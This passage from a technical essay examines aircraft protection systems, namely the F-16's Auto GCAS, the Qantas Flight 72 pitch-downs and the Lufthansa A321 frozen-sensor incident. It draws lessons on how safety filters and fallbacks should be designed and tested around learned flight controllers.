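Research on learning controllers is also moving towards filters. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) concerns a small uncrewed aeroplane whose controller adapts through learning, as the network on the NF-15B did. Such an aircraft is difficult to filter because the controller may change how it responds while the filter is simulating its backup manoeuvre. The simulation remains valid whatever the network has learned if the backup uses a separate, fixed control law, but if the adaptive controller flies the manoeuvre, the filter's guarantee depends on the network it was meant to guard against.

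## What protection systems in service show

A campaign of a few dozen flights is too short to show how often a protection layer acts when it shouldn't, or what it does in the rare case that its sensors are wrong. Fighters and airliners with automatic protection have flown long enough to provide some evidence on both, though none of it involves a learned controller. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system supervises a human pilot, and the envelope protection in Airbus airliners supervises a human pilot or a conventional autopilot. How often pilots and conventional autopilots need protection is therefore weak evidence of how often a learned controller would. Faults in the protection itself are more relevant, because a monitor depends on its sensors in the same way whether a human or a network is flying.

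### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, for example while distracted or unconscious. DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

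Auto GCAS repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull.
2. It compares this path with the terrain, using GPS and a stored map of ground heights. It adds a safety buffer to the terrain.
3. If the path clears the buffer, the pilot's commands pass unchanged.
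4. If the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls.
5. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

The designers chose a single escape manoeuvre that they could verify in advance, rather than calculating the best escape for each situation. The manoeuvre also resembles what pilots learn to do, which Hobbs and colleagues say helped pilots accept the system.

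In May 2016 Auto GCAS saved the student pilot mentioned earlier, who had passed out in a turn. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, first told him to recover when the aircraft was at 12,500 feet, and was shouting for the third time when the system acted at about 9,000 feet. At the average rate of descent, the instructor reacted about four seconds before the system, which its designers had intended to act that late.

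### What counts as a needless recovery

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To avoid doing harm, the system stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landing. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

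This order gives up some protection so that pilots will leave the system on. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Suppose a cautious system would prevent 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but pilots leave it off half the time. If the risk of a collision is the same during both halves, the system prevents only 49% overall. A system that prevents 90% and always stays on would prevent many more collisions.

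To avoid false fly-ups, the developers defined a recovery as nuisance-free if it began after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To find out when pilots would pull up, they ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated its timing and their own anxiety.

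The developers measured the results as "time available", which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They counted a recovery as a nuisance if it started with more than 1.5 seconds available, and as too late if it started with less than zero.

The usable window can be very small in metres. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up with the wings already level loses 137 metres of height, by the earlier formula. The 1.5 seconds add another 150 metres, so the recovery has to start between 137 and 287 metres above the ground. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, the window runs from 4 to 30 metres. A 30-metre error in the terrain map would barely matter in the steep dive, but it is larger than the whole window in the shallow descent. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore include terrain data accurate enough for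 both safe and nuisance-free operation.

A test team can reuse time available as a measurement more easily than it can reuse the 1.5-second threshold. Time available describes the aircraft and its fallback, so it works for any controller. The threshold is based on human comfort, which doesn't apply to an agent. An alert pilot rarely enters the last 1.5 seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable, but an agent may fly there routinely if training rewards it for flying low. The fallback would then have to work far more often than it does for a human, so even a small chance of failure each time would matter more.

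### The saves and the crashes that remain

Before the system entered service, a test team flew an F-16 for 141 hours, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if every recovery worked, the tests would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 530 recoveries fail.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. These figures are good evidence that the recovery works in real emergencies, although each save involves a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time. The published figures don't include needless recoveries, so readers can't calculate a nuisance rate from them. The Air Force could calculate one, because the system records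 data on every activation.

AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. This is a developer's estimate, and checking it would require counting the equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. Some of the remaining crashes follow directly from the ranked rules. The system can't help a pilot who flies into a hill while it is switched off or disabled by a failed subsystem.

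A system that prevents controlled flight into terrain does not prevent other kinds of accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an Air Force estimate that controlled flight into terrain causes 75% of F-16 deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses. The difference makes sense because a pilot with a failed engine usually has time to eject, while a pilot who doesn't see the ground coming has no reason to. Even if the 98% estimate is right, about three-quarters of aircraft losses and just over a quarter of deaths would remain. A test team that protects an agent against one hazard should likewise expect losses from others.

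### Qantas Flight 72: two false readings 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers pushed the nose down. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, records injuries to at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew.

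The A330 has three units that each send angle of attack and other measurements to the flight control computers. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. It had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. Investigators never found what triggered this.

The computers normally used the average of the first two angles of attack and checked both against the median of all three. This arrangement could handle a sensor that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, one that drifted, or one that produced a single spike. Airbus later reproduced the recorded elevator movement in simulation with a less obvious sequence, which ATSB describes in detail:

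1. A spike from the first unit differed too much from the median. The computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, a second spike had begun. The computers accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third, and averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees to get about 26.
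4. The stall protection responded with 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees.

The designers had assumed that a reading would be good again after 1.2 seconds. For about 1.8 seconds during the pitch-down, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft descended 650 feet.

Redundant computers didn't prevent a second pitch-down. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and their results differed because they sampled the spikes at slightly different moments. The system therefore switched control of the elevators from the first computer to the second, which ran the same algorithm. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the second computer commanded a smaller one.

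An engineer who knew where to look could have found the weakness within about a dozen runs by injecting two half-second spikes and varying the gap between them in steps of a tenth of a second. But Airbus's reviews, safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit. A team that injects faults into a monitor's inputs should therefore try repeated faults, with gaps close to the duration of each timer in the software.

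Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the faulty unit and then redesigned the algorithm. The US FAA required operators to modify or replace all three primary flight control computers. The manufacturer of the measuring unit also improved the unit's ability to detect errors in the data it sends.

This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which the flaw changed an aircraft's flight path. With only one event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6 million hours, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was within the probability that certification rules allow for a "hazardous" effect, so a protection system can meet its safety target and still injure 119 people in one flight.

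### The Lufthansa A321: two frozen sensors against a good one

Ice can block two angle-of-attack sensors on the same climb. When Airbus developed the A330, it recognised that two similar false readings would outvote a correct third, but it considered a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable".

The *Interim Report* (2015) of the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) describes a Lufthansa A321 flight from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35°C, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors stuck at a reading of about 4.5 degrees. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the blockage to water that froze inside the sensors' mountings. Later examination found no damage or contamination that would explain it.

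At first the frozen readings did no harm, because 4.5 degrees was plausible and below the limit at which the stall protection acts. That limit falls as Mach number rises. By Mach 0.675 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen readings, and when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down.

When the sensors work, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack, and the protection stops pushing the nose down. Here the measurement could not change, so the push continued. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet.

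Under this protection, the position of the stick sets a target angle of attack. Releasing the stick sets the target to the 4.2-degree limit, and pulling it fully back sets it to a maximum, which was 5.8 degrees at Mach 0.675. The pilots could stop the descent only by commanding an angle at least as high as the frozen reading. The limit and the maximum both fell as the aircraft sped up, and at Mach 0.79 the commander had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back. Airbus later warned that in some cases even pulling the stick fully back might not be enough.

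About a minute after the protection acted, the computers rejected the third unit, the only one with a correct angle of attack, because its reading differed from the other two. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and sent messages to the airline's technicians. The technicians first suggested switching off the third unit, which changed nothing because the computers had already rejected it. They later realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. When the crew switched off the second unit, the computers no longer had enough data for the stall protection and shut it down. The crew regained normal control 55 minutes after the protection activated and landed safely in Munich.

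In December, Airbus issued an emergency procedure telling crews in this situation to switch off two of the three units. This stops a false activation by removing the protection altogether. The FAA later required operators to replace some sensors and to inspect and test others. Another FAA order required software that could better detect blocked sensors, including when several are blocked at once.

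Blocked angle-of-attack sensors proved difficult to detect. The FAA ordered a further upgrade for the A330 after reports of blockages that improved software had failed to detect. It also reports that all the sensors on an Airbus of the A330 or A340 family became blocked during a climb and the stall protection activated. Where voting fails, a monitor could compare the measured angle with airspeed and load factor, since an aircraft that speeds up in level flight needs a smaller angle of attack. But this check depends on an accurate model of the aircraft.

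The two cases show that the protection can be the source of the danger, since in both the pilots were flying normally and the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. Neither investigation estimated how many stalls the same protection has prevented, so the cases don't show that the aircraft would be safer without it.

### How much authority a false reading gets

The protection layer's authority limits the harm a false reading can do. On the X-62A, a false trip usually delays the test by a few minutes, whereas a filter responds to a false reading by flying a manoeuvre. If its altitude reading is 500 metres too low, the filter may calculate that the aircraft is already below its altitude floor and command a full pull-up. It would override the agent during the pull-up, even if another aircraft were overhead.

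Designers can restrict this authority where a mistake would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been high for two seconds. The computers rejected any sensor that stayed wrong for one second, so spikes from a single unit could not trigger the protection near the ground. The restriction also delayed the response to a real stall. A test team could similarly limit how hard or how long a filter may manoeuvre, provided the filter can still recover the aircraft.

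A computer fault, like false sensor data, can make a protection system move the controls wrongly. In November 2025 the FAA (2026) ordered the replacement or modification of certain elevator and aileron computers after an A320 briefly pitched down without being commanded to. The FAA doesn't describe this as a false activation of the envelope protection, but on these aircraft the computers of this type that move the elevators also run the protection, so a fault in one of them can bypass every check on the sensors.

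A protection layer also needs a rule for what to do when it detects a fault in its own data. Auto GCAS becomes inactive, which makes sense because a trained pilot is already flying. With an agent under test, the same rule would leave an unproven network in control without protection, so control should pass to the safety pilot, as in Have Leash. The pilot must also be able to switch off a faulty filter at once, unlike the A321's crew, who first had to work out which sensor was wrong.

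An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its radio link has no pilot to take over. If its angle-of-attack sensors also freeze, its last fallback must be a manoeuvre it can fly without them, such as holding a fixed pitch and throttle setting. That manoeuvre needs its own tests because the aircraft will use it only after part of the normal protection has failed.
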